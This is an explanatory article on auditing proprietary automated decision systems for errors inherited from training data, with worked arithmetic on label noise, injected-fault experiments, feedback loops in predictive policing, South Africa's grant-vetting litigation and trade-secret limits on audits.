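# Auditing proprietary automated decision systems for errors inherited from training data

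## What an inherited error is and who can audit for it

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or amount that largely determines the decision. Public agencies use such systems to vet benefit claims and set hours of home care. Lenders use them to grant credit, employers to sort job applications, and police forces to choose whom to watch. The vendor is the company that builds and controls the system, and the deployer is the agency, employer, hospital or lender that uses it on people. Sometimes one organization is both, but often the deployer has bought a system and never seen how it works.

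Some automated decision systems apply rules written by people, such as "refuse the grant if monthly income exceeds a set sum". Others learn their rules from records of past cases, and only these can inherit errors. The vendor gathers the records, known as the training data. Each record contains inputs (such as age, income, diagnoses and earlier claims) and a label, which is the recorded outcome the system learns to predict, such as whether an investigator found an overpayment or a borrower defaulted. A training program then adjusts the model, a formula with many adjustable numbers, until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible overall. This procedure doesn't check whether the labels are true. If caseworkers recorded an overpayment only because a form was misread, the program still fits the model to that false label.

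Given a new person's details, the model returns a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the outcome is. A threshold turns the score into a decision. For example, an agency might score 1,000 benefit recipients for overpayment, 100 of whom had actually been overpaid, and investigate everyone who scores above 0.7.

| | Really overpaid | Not overpaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
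| Score above 0.7: investigate | 60 | 90 (false positives) | 150 |
| Score of 0.7 or below: leave alone | 40 (false negatives) | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A false positive occurs when the system predicts an outcome that is absent, and a false negative occurs when it misses an outcome that is present. The false positive rate here is 90 out of 900, or 10 per cent, and the false negative rate is 40 out of 100, or 40 per cent. A vendor could truthfully say that the system wrongly flags only one in ten of the people who did nothing wrong, and a critic could truthfully reply that such people make up 90 of the 150 under investigation. Raising the threshold would spare some of those 90 but miss more of the people who were overpaid. "Positive" means only that the system predicted whatever it looks for, so in a system that looks for eligibility, a person wrongly refused is a false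 negative.

The choice of rate also matters when an auditor compares groups. A group gap is the difference between two groups in a rate such as approvals or errors, and the same decisions can show a wide gap on one rate and none on another. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US criminal courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared false positive rates and argued that the tool discriminated against Black defendants. The developer used the same data to reply that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same chance of reoffending in each group.

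A deeper problem with the table is that someone has to fill in the "really overpaid" column. Suppose the agency's investigators do this, and they still misread the form that their predecessors misread when they created the training data. If they wrongly recorded 30 of the 60 apparent successes as overpaid, the system has 120 false positives, not 90, and four in five of its investigations are mistaken. The agency cannot detect this from its own figures, because the same mistake affects both the prediction and the outcomes used to check it. Auditors therefore look for an independent outcome, a measure of what really happened to people that does not come from the source of the training labels. The findings of a tribunal that heard each case afresh might serve.

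Those 30 people are victims of inherited error, which is a wrong decision caused by the training data rather than by the facts someone entered about the person.

### Four causes of a wrong decision

If a system refuses home care to a woman who needs it, the refusal may have any of four causes, and the repair depends on which it is.

The training data may be faulty because past assessors understated the needs of a group of people. This is a one-sided label error, meaning that the wrong labels run mostly in one direction or fall mostly on one group. Random errors in both directions partly cancel out over many records, but a model learns a one-sided error as though it were a real pattern. Idaho's formula for care budgets under Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, is a documented case of faulty records. Records can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. A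 stand-in target is a quantity that the system predicts, because it was recorded, in place of the one that matters. For example, a hospital's model may predict the cost of care, which the hospital then reads as medical need. With either fault, every entry in a person's file can be correct and the system's answer still wrong, both for that person and for everyone with a similar file.

The facts about the applicant may be wrong because a clerk mistyped her income, say, or a database still lists a job she has left. An auditor can check for this by correcting the entry and running the case again. If the refusal becomes an approval, the incorrect entry caused the refusal.

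A rule that people set themselves may be badly written, so that the software follows it correctly but computes something other than what the law or policy requires.

Or the records may have been accurate when the vendor collected them, but rents, jobs or illnesses have changed since training. Vadlamani and colleagues add that people also change their behaviour in response to a system's outputs, which can amplify a bias, and that testing before launch cannot fully anticipate either these responses or changes in the world. The remedy for outdated records is newer data, since the old records contain no mistakes to correct.

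These causes can lead to one another. An out-of-date employment register gives an official faulty facts when they look up an applicant. If a vendor later trains a model on the resulting refusals, the register has also made the training data faulty.

### South Africa's grant checks as a contrast case

An automated system can reject large numbers of eligible people without using a learned model. South Africa created the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults under 60 who cannot support themselves. It pays 370 rand a month, about 23 US dollars, and roughly 8 million people receive it. The government estimates that about 18.3 million people have incomes low enough to qualify.

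Brenton van Vrede, a manager at the South African Social Security Agency, which runs the grant, described the vetting to May (2026) for *Digital Profiteers (Part One)*, an investigation for the campaign group Open Secrets. The agency compares each applicant's details with government databases, including the state payroll, the unemployment insurance fund, the student aid scheme and the tax register. It also sends a file to the commercial banks, which add up the money that came into each applicant's account and report whether the total exceeds the income limit of 624 rand. The bank check is repeated every month. None of this involves training data or labels. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) describes the same matching of databases and bank accounts, although its headline uses the term "AI".

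Two of the four causes applied here: faulty facts in the databases and a badly written rule in the bank check. The tax data lagged by up to 18 months, employers did not always update the unemployment records, and van Vrede conceded that "a lot of people got excluded that should not have been excluded". Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother, lost the grant in January 2023 after the bank check found additional income. She said the only money she had received was 1,000 rand towards her mother's burial.

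Van Vrede considered errors in the bank check unlikely because the program only sums deposits. Bank staff who looked into early complaints were checking whether the program had malfunctioned. The arithmetic is probably correct, but if a funeral contribution is not income, a correct sum can still lead to a wrong refusal. An audit that checked only whether the program worked as its designers intended would have passed it.

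The High Court in Pretoria ruled on this question in January 2025, in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). Judge Twala held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. The judge declared the database checks and the bank check unconstitutional, along with a regulation that barred people from submitting new evidence when they appealed against a refusal.

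The number of people the system wrongly refused is less certain than the headline figures suggest. The organisations that brought the case cited a 2021 research report that put false rejections at 35 per cent, or 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. The researchers inferred that rate from how often South Africans change jobs and from the age of the unemployment data, which was one to two years old; they did not re-examine a sample of refusals. Roberts (2026) reported in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that, at the appeal hearing, the organisations cited a 33 per cent database error rate and said officials rejected 99 per cent of applicants' appeals. The 99 per cent figure is weak evidence of whether the original refusals were correct, because where appellants may not bring new evidence, reviewers see the same data and will mostly reach the same answer, right or wrong.

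Changing one rule can reverse a very large number of decisions at once. According to the South African Government's *SASSA Plan Reduces SRD Grant Rejection Rates*, about 1.9 million people who had been receiving the grant lost it in a single month, when the agency first added the bank check at this stage. Some of them may really have had an income, so not all of these reversals were necessarily errors.

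The government appealed, which suspends Twala's order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment, and it had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The ruling will affect what counts as an error. The government reads "income" as any money that comes in, and argued in the High Court that a narrower reading could cost up to an extra 60 billion rand a year. On the government's reading, Sibya's refusal was a correct application of a harsh rule. An auditor must settle what makes a decision wrong before counting wrong decisions, and the parties in South Africa are still disputing that standard.

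### Auditors, access and what "proprietary" covers

Audits differ in who carries them out and what the auditor is allowed to see. Internal auditors work for the vendor or the deployer. Hired auditors are outsiders paid by the vendor or deployer and given access on agreed terms. Independent auditors answer to neither, and include regulators, university researchers, journalists, campaign groups and claimants' expert witnesses.

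The least an auditor can receive is summary figures, such as approval rates by sex or region. The auditor can use these to calculate a group gap, but has to trust that the vendor counted correctly. Records of each real person's inputs, score and decision are better, because the auditor can check them for factual errors and compare the decisions with an independent outcome. An auditor who is allowed to send queries can run experiments. In a paired test, the auditor submits two cases that differ in one respect, such as the applicant's sex, and compares the outputs. An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs has black-box access.

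White-box access also shows the auditor the model's internal workings, including which inputs it uses, how much weight each carries and where the threshold lies. The auditor can then find proxy features, which are inputs that reveal a protected attribute such as race or sex without naming it. A postcode, for example, may reveal race in a segregated city. But an auditor who has only the complete model can see that it lowers the score for a certain diagnosis, but not whether the records behind that weight were wrong. To find that out, the auditor needs the training data and documentation showing who recorded the labels and under what instructions. Experiments are needed to determine which level of access is enough to find each type of fault.

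More independent auditors tend to have less access to the system. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own teams typically have white-box access, while trusted third parties have grey-box access, a partial view under controlled conditions. In the same scheme, regulators typically have grey-box or white-box access, and outside researchers, civil society and ordinary users have black-box access. The scheme is offered as an illustration, not a survey, and best fits a company auditing its own product. By contrast, a hospital's internal auditors may have only black-box access to a system bought from a vendor.

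The usual obstacle to an audit is the claim that something is proprietary. Vendors apply that word to four things: the code that takes in a case and returns a result; the model, with its inputs and learned numbers; the data that trained it; and the manuals, which include scoring guides, definitions of each field, and instructions to the staff who enter the facts. The manuals matter because they define the answers. If a form asks whether a person can dress alone, the manual may be the only way to tell whether "yes, on good days" counts as a yes. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that competition is making AI companies more restrictive about their data, model designs and other components.

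The South African judge did not need most of this, because the means test was set out in published regulations and the parties could argue over its wording. A learned model has no such text. The same grants agency also uses a fraud "risk score" to decide whose payments to hold up for identity checks. In GroundUp's *SASSA’s fraud management system is fraught with danger*, campaigners, some from the organisations that brought the court case, complained that they knew neither what data went into the score nor how the agency calculated it. They compared it with a machine-learning system that the city of Rotterdam paused in 2021, in which being a woman, a parent, young or not fluent in Dutch helped to raise a welfare recipient's fraud score. That list does not establish an inherited error, because it does not show whether the city's past fraud records were wrong about such people or had merely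 come from investigating them more often. Outsiders at least learned which inputs mattered in Rotterdam, but they could not say whether the South African score had been learned from past records at all.

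## How errors in training data become wrong decisions

A model learns how often an outcome appears in the records, which may differ from how often it happened. If 30 of every 100 past applicants with a certain age, income and diagnosis are labelled "needed care", a well-fitted model gives the next such applicant a score of about 0.3. If another ten of the 100 needed care but assessors overlooked it, the score should have been 0.4. Simple arithmetic gives the size of such shifts and shows why some errors do little harm while others, no more frequent, reverse decisions.

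### The label-error formula

Consider people who share the same inputs, and let p be the true chance of the outcome among them. Suppose record-keepers enter a share f of the true positives as negative and a share g of the true negatives as positive. Of 100 such people, 100p are truly positive, and the records show a share 1 − f of these as positive. The remaining 100(1 − p) are truly negative, and the records wrongly show a share g of these as positive. A model that fits the records well therefore learns

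q = (1 − f)p + g(1 − p)

where it should have learned p. Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise*, write the same relation as q = (1 − f − g)p + g. In this form it is easy to see that scores which should range from 0 to 1 now range from g to 1 − f.

The system compares its threshold t with q, since nobody can observe p. Rearranging the formula gives the true chance a person needs in order to reach the threshold:

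p ≥ (t − g) / (1 − f − g)

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derived this shifted threshold for t = 0.5 in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. The formula requires f + g to be less than 1. If the sum is exactly 1, the labels carry no information about the truth, and if it is above 1, the model ranks people in reverse. The formula also assumes that the chance of a wrong record depends only on the true outcome, which is often false of real records.

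Random clerical errors affect both labels at about the same rate, so f = g. With a threshold of 0.5, the two kinds of error then cancel. At a 10 per cent error rate, (0.5 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.2) is still 0.5, so everyone gets the same decision they would have got with correct labels. The errors do shift other thresholds. An agency looking for something rare, such as fraud, has reason to choose a lower threshold because it would flag hardly anyone at 0.5. If it chooses 0.2, a 10 per cent error rate makes that threshold act as 0.125, and the agency investigates people whose true chance of fraud is between 12.5 and 20 per cent, although its own policy was to leave them alone. At a threshold of 0.1, the agency would flag everybody, because even a person with no chance of fraud scores 0.1.

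Random errors preserve the order of the scores, because q rises whenever p rises. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves this for a broad class of label errors. An agency that investigates the 500 highest scores, whatever those scores are, would pick the same 500 people as it would without the errors, provided it had enough records. It would need more records than if the labels were correct, because the errors squeeze the scores into a narrower range and make neighbouring cases harder to tell apart.

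Errors of this kind also make a good model look worse than it is. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If one in ten recorded positives and one in ten recorded negatives are wrong, a model whose true figure is 0.90 would measure only 0.82, according to Menon and colleagues' formula. An auditor who gets a low figure on unreliable labels can't tell from it whether the model or the labels caused it.

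One-sided errors change who passes even a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a system awards home care at a score of 0.5 or more, and past assessors missed one in five of the people who needed care (f = 0.2) but never recorded a need that was absent (g = 0). To get care, an applicant's true chance of needing it must then be at least 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625. Someone with a true chance of 0.6 scores 0.48, and the system refuses care. A vendor who knew the error rates could correct for this by lowering the threshold to 0.4. Natarajan and colleagues built similar corrections into training, and on an artificial dataset their methods were still more than 88 per cent accurate with 40 per cent of the labels corrupted.

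That remedy fails when the errors affect only one group. Suppose assessors judge group A correctly but miss one in five needs in group B. An applicant from A whose true chance of needing care is 0.55 scores 0.55, while an applicant from B whose true chance is 0.65 scores 0.52. The applicant more likely to need care now ranks lower, so choosing the highest scores no longer corrects for the errors, and no single threshold is right for both groups. Lowering it to 0.4 for everyone would correct the decisions in B but give care to too many people in A.

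Error rates large enough to matter occur in practice. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (Shaw and Shepherd, 2026) describes a study of 10,335 mothers and children at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in which a research nurse re-read the charts of 996 pairs. The electronic records were wrong about childhood asthma in 10.4 per cent of cases. Only 57 per cent of the children recorded as having asthma had it, while 97 per cent of those recorded as not having it were free of it. These figures imply an f of roughly 0.2 and a g of roughly 0.09, which would make a 0.5 threshold act as about 0.58. The nurse's sample deliberately favoured informative cases, so the rates across all the records may differ. In the same records, the error rate was 0.4 per cent for sex, 0.6 per cent for childhood obesity and 25 per cent for insurance status. A vendor's overall accuracy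 figure for a database is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the field used as the label.

### What happens when researchers inject errors

The formula describes a model that fits perfectly. To see how real models behave, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, deliberately introduced faults into the training data of seven public datasets. Five are tables covering income, reoffending, local crime rates, employment and credit, and two are collections of chest X-rays and images of skin conditions. In each dataset, they picked a historically disadvantaged group and either changed some of its positive labels to negative or removed some of its members. They added no faults to the test data. They repeated every experiment ten times and withheld the protected attribute from the model's inputs.

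The main measure was the gap in true positive rates, which is the share of real positives the model finds in the advantaged group minus the share it finds in the other group. A positive label generally leads to a benefit such as credit or medical attention, so a wide gap means the model overlooks a larger share of deserving people in the other group. The table gives the average gaps for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs, and for neural networks on the two image collections. The last column shows how well the other inputs reveal a person's group, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

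| Dataset and attribute | No injected fault | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), gender | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| Adult (income), marital status | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| Compas (reoffending), race | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
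| Crime (local crime rates), race | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Folktables (employment), race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| German (credit), age | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), gender | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin), skin type | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

Flipping a fifth of women's positive labels raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.21 in the Adult data and from 0.01 to 0.09 in the chest X-rays. With a fifth of the labels flipped, the change was statistically significant in four of the eight comparisons: both Adult comparisons, the X-ray comparison and the skin image comparison. In the Compas and Folktables data, even flipping every positive label in the group produced no significant change.

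Proxy features account for much of this difference. The model isn't given a person's group, so it can lower one group's scores only if other inputs reveal the group. Suppose that two groups are the same size and have the same real needs, but assessors missed one in five needs in group B and none in group A. If the inputs reveal the group, the model fits the two sets of records separately. Members of A then face the correct threshold, a 0.5 chance of real need, while the threshold for members of B is 0.625. If the inputs reveal nothing about the group, the model fits a single population in which assessors missed one need in ten, and the threshold for everyone is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56.

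The experiments followed this pattern. In the Adult, Crime and chest X-ray data, where proxies are strong, label flipping lowered the disadvantaged group's true positive rate but left the advantaged group's roughly unchanged. In Folktables, German and Compas, the advantaged group's rate fell too. When Ceccon and colleagues deleted the inputs most closely tied to gender from the Adult data, label flipping widened the gap between groups less. Auditors should be careful when interpreting a narrow gap, because label errors may have harmed both groups, and deleting proxies can narrow the gap without correcting the labels.

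Removing people from the training data affected the gaps far less than mislabelling them. Removing 80 per cent of the disadvantaged group changed no gap by more than 0.03. Removing the whole group widened two gaps significantly, to 0.21 for gender in the Adult data and to 0.06 in the X-ray data, but narrowed the gap for marital status from 0.36 to 0.29. Ceccon and colleagues also combined the two faults. In six of the eight comparisons, leaving a group out altogether gave a smaller gap than including it with a fifth of its positive labels flipped. In five of those six, however, the variation between repeated runs was larger than the improvement, so the finding is only suggestive.

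These results run against a common view in research and regulation, described by Ceccon and colleagues, that a model trained on few members of a group will fail to learn what matters for them, so the remedy is more data about them. That argument is sound where the same inputs mean different things in different groups. If a disease presents differently in women, a model trained only on men cannot learn the women's pattern. Where inputs and outcomes are related in much the same way for everyone, examples from one group can teach the model about the other, which may be why removal had so little effect here. The experiments did not vary how much the groups differed in this respect, so they cannot show how often each situation occurs. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their findings to excuse a lack of inclusion. They recommend that developers with only a few carefully labelled records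 from a disadvantaged group reserve them for testing, where they can expose errors, before using any for training.

Randomly flipped labels are an imperfect guide to real mistakes. Ceccon and colleagues chose at random which of a group's positive labels to flip, so a clear case was as likely to change as a borderline one. Human labellers make more regular errors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates errors caused by hard cases, by a particular labeller's habits, and by passing circumstances such as fatigue. If assessors mostly misjudge borderline applicants, the errors collect near the threshold, where a small change in the score reverses the decision, and the same overall error rate does more harm than random flipping would suggest. If one strict assessor covered one town, the postcode reflects that assessor's habits, and the model gives everyone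 in the town a lower score. The formula still holds for each set of people with the same inputs, but f and g now vary with those inputs, and the model may no longer rank people correctly even within a group.

The original data already contained errors. The X-ray labels, for instance, came from software that extracted diagnoses from radiologists' written reports. Ceccon and colleagues call their test sets "unbiased", meaning only that they added no errors to them. The experiments therefore measure the effect of adding errors to data that already had some.

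### Accurate records of the wrong quantity

A true label can still lead to a wrong decision if it records a stand-in target. Suppose 100 offences take place in each of two districts, and the police record 40 in the first and 10 in the second. A model trained on these records will predict four times as much crime in the first district, and the next year's records will match that prediction if the police work as before. The arithmetic is the same as for a one-sided label error with f at 0.6 in the first district and 0.9 in the second. But an auditor who checks each record against its source will find no mistakes, because every recorded offence took place.

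The gap between the two quantities does harm when it differs between groups. The best-known example is a US health algorithm that predicted the cost of care instead of illness. If a hospital spends 20 per cent less on one group's patients than on equally sick patients in another group, a perfect forecast of spending makes the first group look less ill. More data of the same kind, or a better-fitting model, will reproduce the shortfall more exactly. Ceccon and colleagues advise developers to compare several possible targets before choosing one. An auditor can make the same comparison to see whose position changes when a different target replaces the vendor's.

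### Missing records, broken links and default values

Missing records distort what a model learns when they are missing more often for some people than for others, whereas records missing at random make it less precise. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) summarises a test of this by Akpinar and colleagues, who simulated crimes across Bogotá's districts and then deleted some in line with how often victims in each district report crimes to the police. Two forecasting models, one of them a plain moving average, predicted too few crime hotspots in districts where victims seldom report. Officers' choices about where to patrol did not affect the data, so the distortion came entirely from differences in reporting. Records can also drop out while a developer prepares the data, as many did when Idaho built its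 Medicaid formula.

A failed match between databases makes an existing record look missing. A developer who wants to predict hospital admissions may have to match a social care database with a hospital database by name and date of birth. If someone has changed their surname, or two clerks have spelled a foreign name differently, the match can fail. If that person was admitted to hospital, a program that treats "no admission found" as "not admitted" creates a false negative label. These failures would mainly affect people who change their names when they marry, or whose names clerks find unfamiliar, so the labels would understate their admissions even though no one judged them unfairly.

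One wrong entry can also cause several other errors. Shaw and Shepherd give the example of a wrong date of diagnosis. A program that looks up the patient's condition at diagnosis will take it from the wrong date, and any calculation of the time from diagnosis to a later event will also be wrong. They also cite audits of HIV patients' records in which up to 56 per cent of the entries for some key variables were wrong. They attribute these errors partly to the automated programs researchers use to build their variables, which can miss or misread what is in the file.

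A default value is an entry that software fills in when a person leaves a field blank, and it does harm when a model is trained on it as if it were a real answer. Suppose an assessment form asks how many times a person fell in the past year, and the database stores a blank as zero. The training data contains 1,000 records with zero falls. In 600 of them the person truly had no falls, and 60 of those people needed daily care. In the other 400 nobody asked the question, perhaps because the person was too ill for a full assessment, and 200 of those people needed daily care. The model gives everyone with zero recorded falls a score of 0.26, because 260 of the 1,000 needed care. Scored separately, the people who had no falls would get 0.10 and the people nobody asked would get 0.50. If applicants need a score of at least 0.4 to receive care, the system refuses every future applicant whose assessor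 skips the question, although half of them need care.

The error in this example is in an input. Every label is correct, so the label-error formula does not detect the error. Correcting one applicant's file only partly helps that applicant, because the model has learned a misleading meaning for "zero" and will apply it to people who truly had no falls.

### Outcomes recorded only for selected people

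Some outcomes can be observed only after a favourable decision. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that a hiring system receives performance data only on people the employer hired, and that a system for predicting reoffending learns only from prisoners who were released.

The selection matters most when the people who made it used information that the records lack. At a hypothetical bank, 1,000 people with no credit history apply for loans. Loan officers lend to 200 whom they have met and found reliable, and 10 of these default, a rate of 5 per cent. If the bank had lent to all the applicants, 200 would have defaulted, or 20 per cent. The bank has no record of the officers' judgments of reliability, so the model predicts a 5 per cent default rate for all applicants without a credit history, including those the officers turned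 away.

Once the system is in use, errors against applicants can last longer than errors in their favour. If a lender wrongly approves someone, it eventually sees a default, which the next round of training can take into account. But if it refuses someone who would have repaid, it never gets a record of a repaid loan. This gap also limits an audit, because an auditor can use the lender's records to count the bad loans among those approved, but not the refused applicants who would have repaid.

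The way an agency records uninvestigated cases can also introduce errors into benefit fraud data. Suppose that 10 per cent of the people in each of two groups have received an overpayment, and that investigators check a random half of one group and a random tenth of the other. If the developer trains only on the investigated cases, both groups show a rate of 10 per cent, which is correct. If the developer counts everyone else as "no overpayment", the recorded rates are 5 per cent and 1 per cent, and the model learns that one group is five times as risky as the other. For the Rotterdam fraud score, it was unclear whether the records labelled negative included people nobody had investigated. An auditor needs to know whether each negative label came from an investigation.

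### Feedback from decisions to data

Feedback occurs when a system's decisions determine which records it is trained on next. In predictive policing, the standard example, the software uses past crime records to choose where officers patrol, the officers record offences in the places they patrol, and those records go back into the software.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined this process with data from Oakland, California. To estimate drug crime without relying on police records, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matches the city's real make-up. By this estimate, drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but the police data showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as in the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through an algorithm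 published by PredPol, a large US vendor of predictive policing software, and noted which parts of the city it would have marked for extra patrols on each day of 2011. Black residents would have come under targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

So far the simulation had shown a system copying a distortion in its records. Lum and Isaac then added feedback by assuming that officers sent to a marked area would find 20 per cent more crime there, and including those extra crimes in the data for later predictions. The gap between the predicted crime rate in marked areas and the lower rate elsewhere grew steadily, compared with a run without the extra crimes. No police force had acted on these forecasts, and, as The Markup (2021) notes, the study did not use any predictions that PredPol had issued.

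PredPol objected that it does not forecast drug crime. In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, MacDonald, speaking for the company, said it leaves out drug offences because officers and neighbourhoods can differ in how strictly they enforce the law. The company's defence implies that selectively recorded data would mislead its product. Lum replied to this and other criticisms in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. Crimes that residents report can be unrepresentative too, since some neighbourhoods report more than others. The feedback result also does not depend on the map of drug use, which critics doubted because people do not always take drugs at home.

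The company's founders had their own field evidence. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day officers received a map of twenty small target areas where burglary, car theft or theft from cars was forecast. Either the algorithm or a human analyst, assigned at random, drew the map, and officers did not know which. The shares of arrested people who were Black, Latino and white were similar on algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the target areas were about twice as high on algorithm days, but so was recorded crime, and arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

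The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more unequal than the analysts' maps did. It cannot show that either kind of map was fair, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, because arrests might have been biased with both. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting feedback because algorithm days and analyst days alternated within the same divisions, so whatever officers recorded on one day entered the crime history used to make the next day's map, whichever kind it was. Brantingham and colleagues add that pessimism might be warranted for systems that learn from arrests or from crimes that police pursue at their own discretion.

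Ensign and colleagues asked whether the loop comes from Oakland's data or from the method itself. They modelled the system as an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two districts. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The mixture of colours represents the system's estimate of where crime happens. When the two districts have equal crime rates, the mixture settles at a proportion that depends on chance and on the starting mixture, so the system never learns that the rates are equal. When the rates are 10 and 11 per cent, the police end up patrolling only the second district, although a correct allocation would send them there about 52 per cent of the time.

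This extreme outcome depends on the police learning only of crimes they discover themselves. Residents report crimes in both districts wherever the patrols go, and these reports limit the feedback loop. If reported and discovered crimes carry equal weight and residents report at the true rates, Ensign and colleagues' equation gives the second district about 54 per cent of patrols, which is less than two percentage points from the correct share. The strength of the loop therefore depends heavily on how much of a system's data comes from its own decisions, and an auditor should ask for that share before assuming that a loop has run away. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol's algorithm with both kinds of record, it still failed to settle on the correct rates.

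Even simple methods can create feedback loops. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore with PredPol's algorithm and with hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers wherever recent crimes cluster. They varied the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents' reports counted, and ran each of the eight resulting settings twenty times. Both methods tended to concentrate patrols over time. PredPol's algorithm detected the most crime on average in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest difference in police presence between Black and White neighbourhoods in five, but its bias grew faster, so a longer run might have reversed the comparison. In some settings the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods. Which neighbourhoods get more patrols thus depends on the city and its records, and an auditor can't assume the pattern found in Oakland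 will hold elsewhere. The study treated the crimes known to Baltimore's police as all the crimes in the city, so it could track how new distortions grew but could not measure those already in the records.

Ensign and colleagues also found a way to break the feedback loop without examining how the software works. If police go to one district 90 per cent of the time, nine in ten discovered crimes will come from there even when the true rates are equal. They therefore discard 90 per cent of the crimes discovered in that district and 10 per cent of those discovered in the other before feeding the data back into the system. In their simulations, the predictions then fluctuated considerably around the correct rates. The method requires a log of how likely the system was to send officers to each district, and it assumes that crimes are discovered at their true rates once officers are there. It might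 fail in a city like the simulated Bogotá, where victims in some districts seldom report crimes. A lender could not use it for a group it has never lent to, because there would be no outcomes to reweight.

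## Why vendors can refuse an outside audit

Most inherited errors show up only in material that the vendor or deployer holds. A private company has no general duty to show this material to outsiders, so a vendor can refuse an audit unless a statute or contract requires one. It needs a legal argument, usually trade secrecy, only when the request comes from someone with a claim of their own, such as a defendant, a dismissed employee or a journalist using a freedom-of-information law.

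### What a vendor must show to claim a trade secret

The Court of Justice of the European Union set out the EU definition of a trade secret in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). People in the trade must not generally know the information or be able to get it easily, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The holder doesn't have to register or publish it, as a patent would require. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* said AI companies rely on trade-secret lawsuits partly because other intellectual property law gives their technology little protection.

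A trade secret claim can extend to the material an auditor of training data most needs. *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* (Brown, 2026) describes a Texas case in which a former developer of self-driving trucks accused a rival of taking its technology. The secrets it claimed included its methods for categorising and labelling road data. A benefits vendor could make the same claim about its instructions to the staff who labelled past cases, and those instructions may be the only evidence of a one-sided label error. Brown also points out that such know-how can lose much of its value when a new generation of technology arrives. A vendor may therefore struggle to show that the labelling rules for a retired model still have commercial value.

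Calling information a trade secret in a contract is not enough to keep it private when a public agency holds it. In Texas, the company must prove with specific factual evidence that the information is a trade secret. The state's Attorney General has told a school district that promising a supplier confidentiality does not remove the district's duty to disclose. In another case, two education companies sent no comments when asked why their material should stay private, and the Attorney General found no basis for protecting it.

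### Trade secrets against the right to contest a decision

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores, among other reasons, when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that he couldn't verify the scores because the developer, Northpointe, treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

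The court reasoned that Loomis and the judge had seen the same report. The report listed 21 questions and answers, one of which recorded 12 previous arrests. Loomis could check these answers and use other information to argue that the scores were wrong. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without the scores.

A defendant who checks his own data can catch wrong facts about himself, but not errors inherited from training data. A man who confirms that he has 12 arrests doesn't know how much they raised his score, or whether the records behind that weight reflect how often people offended or how closely the police watched them. Secrecy also kept facts from the court in State v. Loomis. Loomis said COMPAS treated gender as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each offender with others of the same gender. The court did not settle which was true,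 yet held that using gender promoted accuracy.

The court did impose conditions. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. They must also receive a written warning stating, among other things, that the developer has withheld how the scores work, that nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised concerns that it rates too many minority offenders as high risk. The warning may make a judge more sceptical, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether a particular score is wrong.

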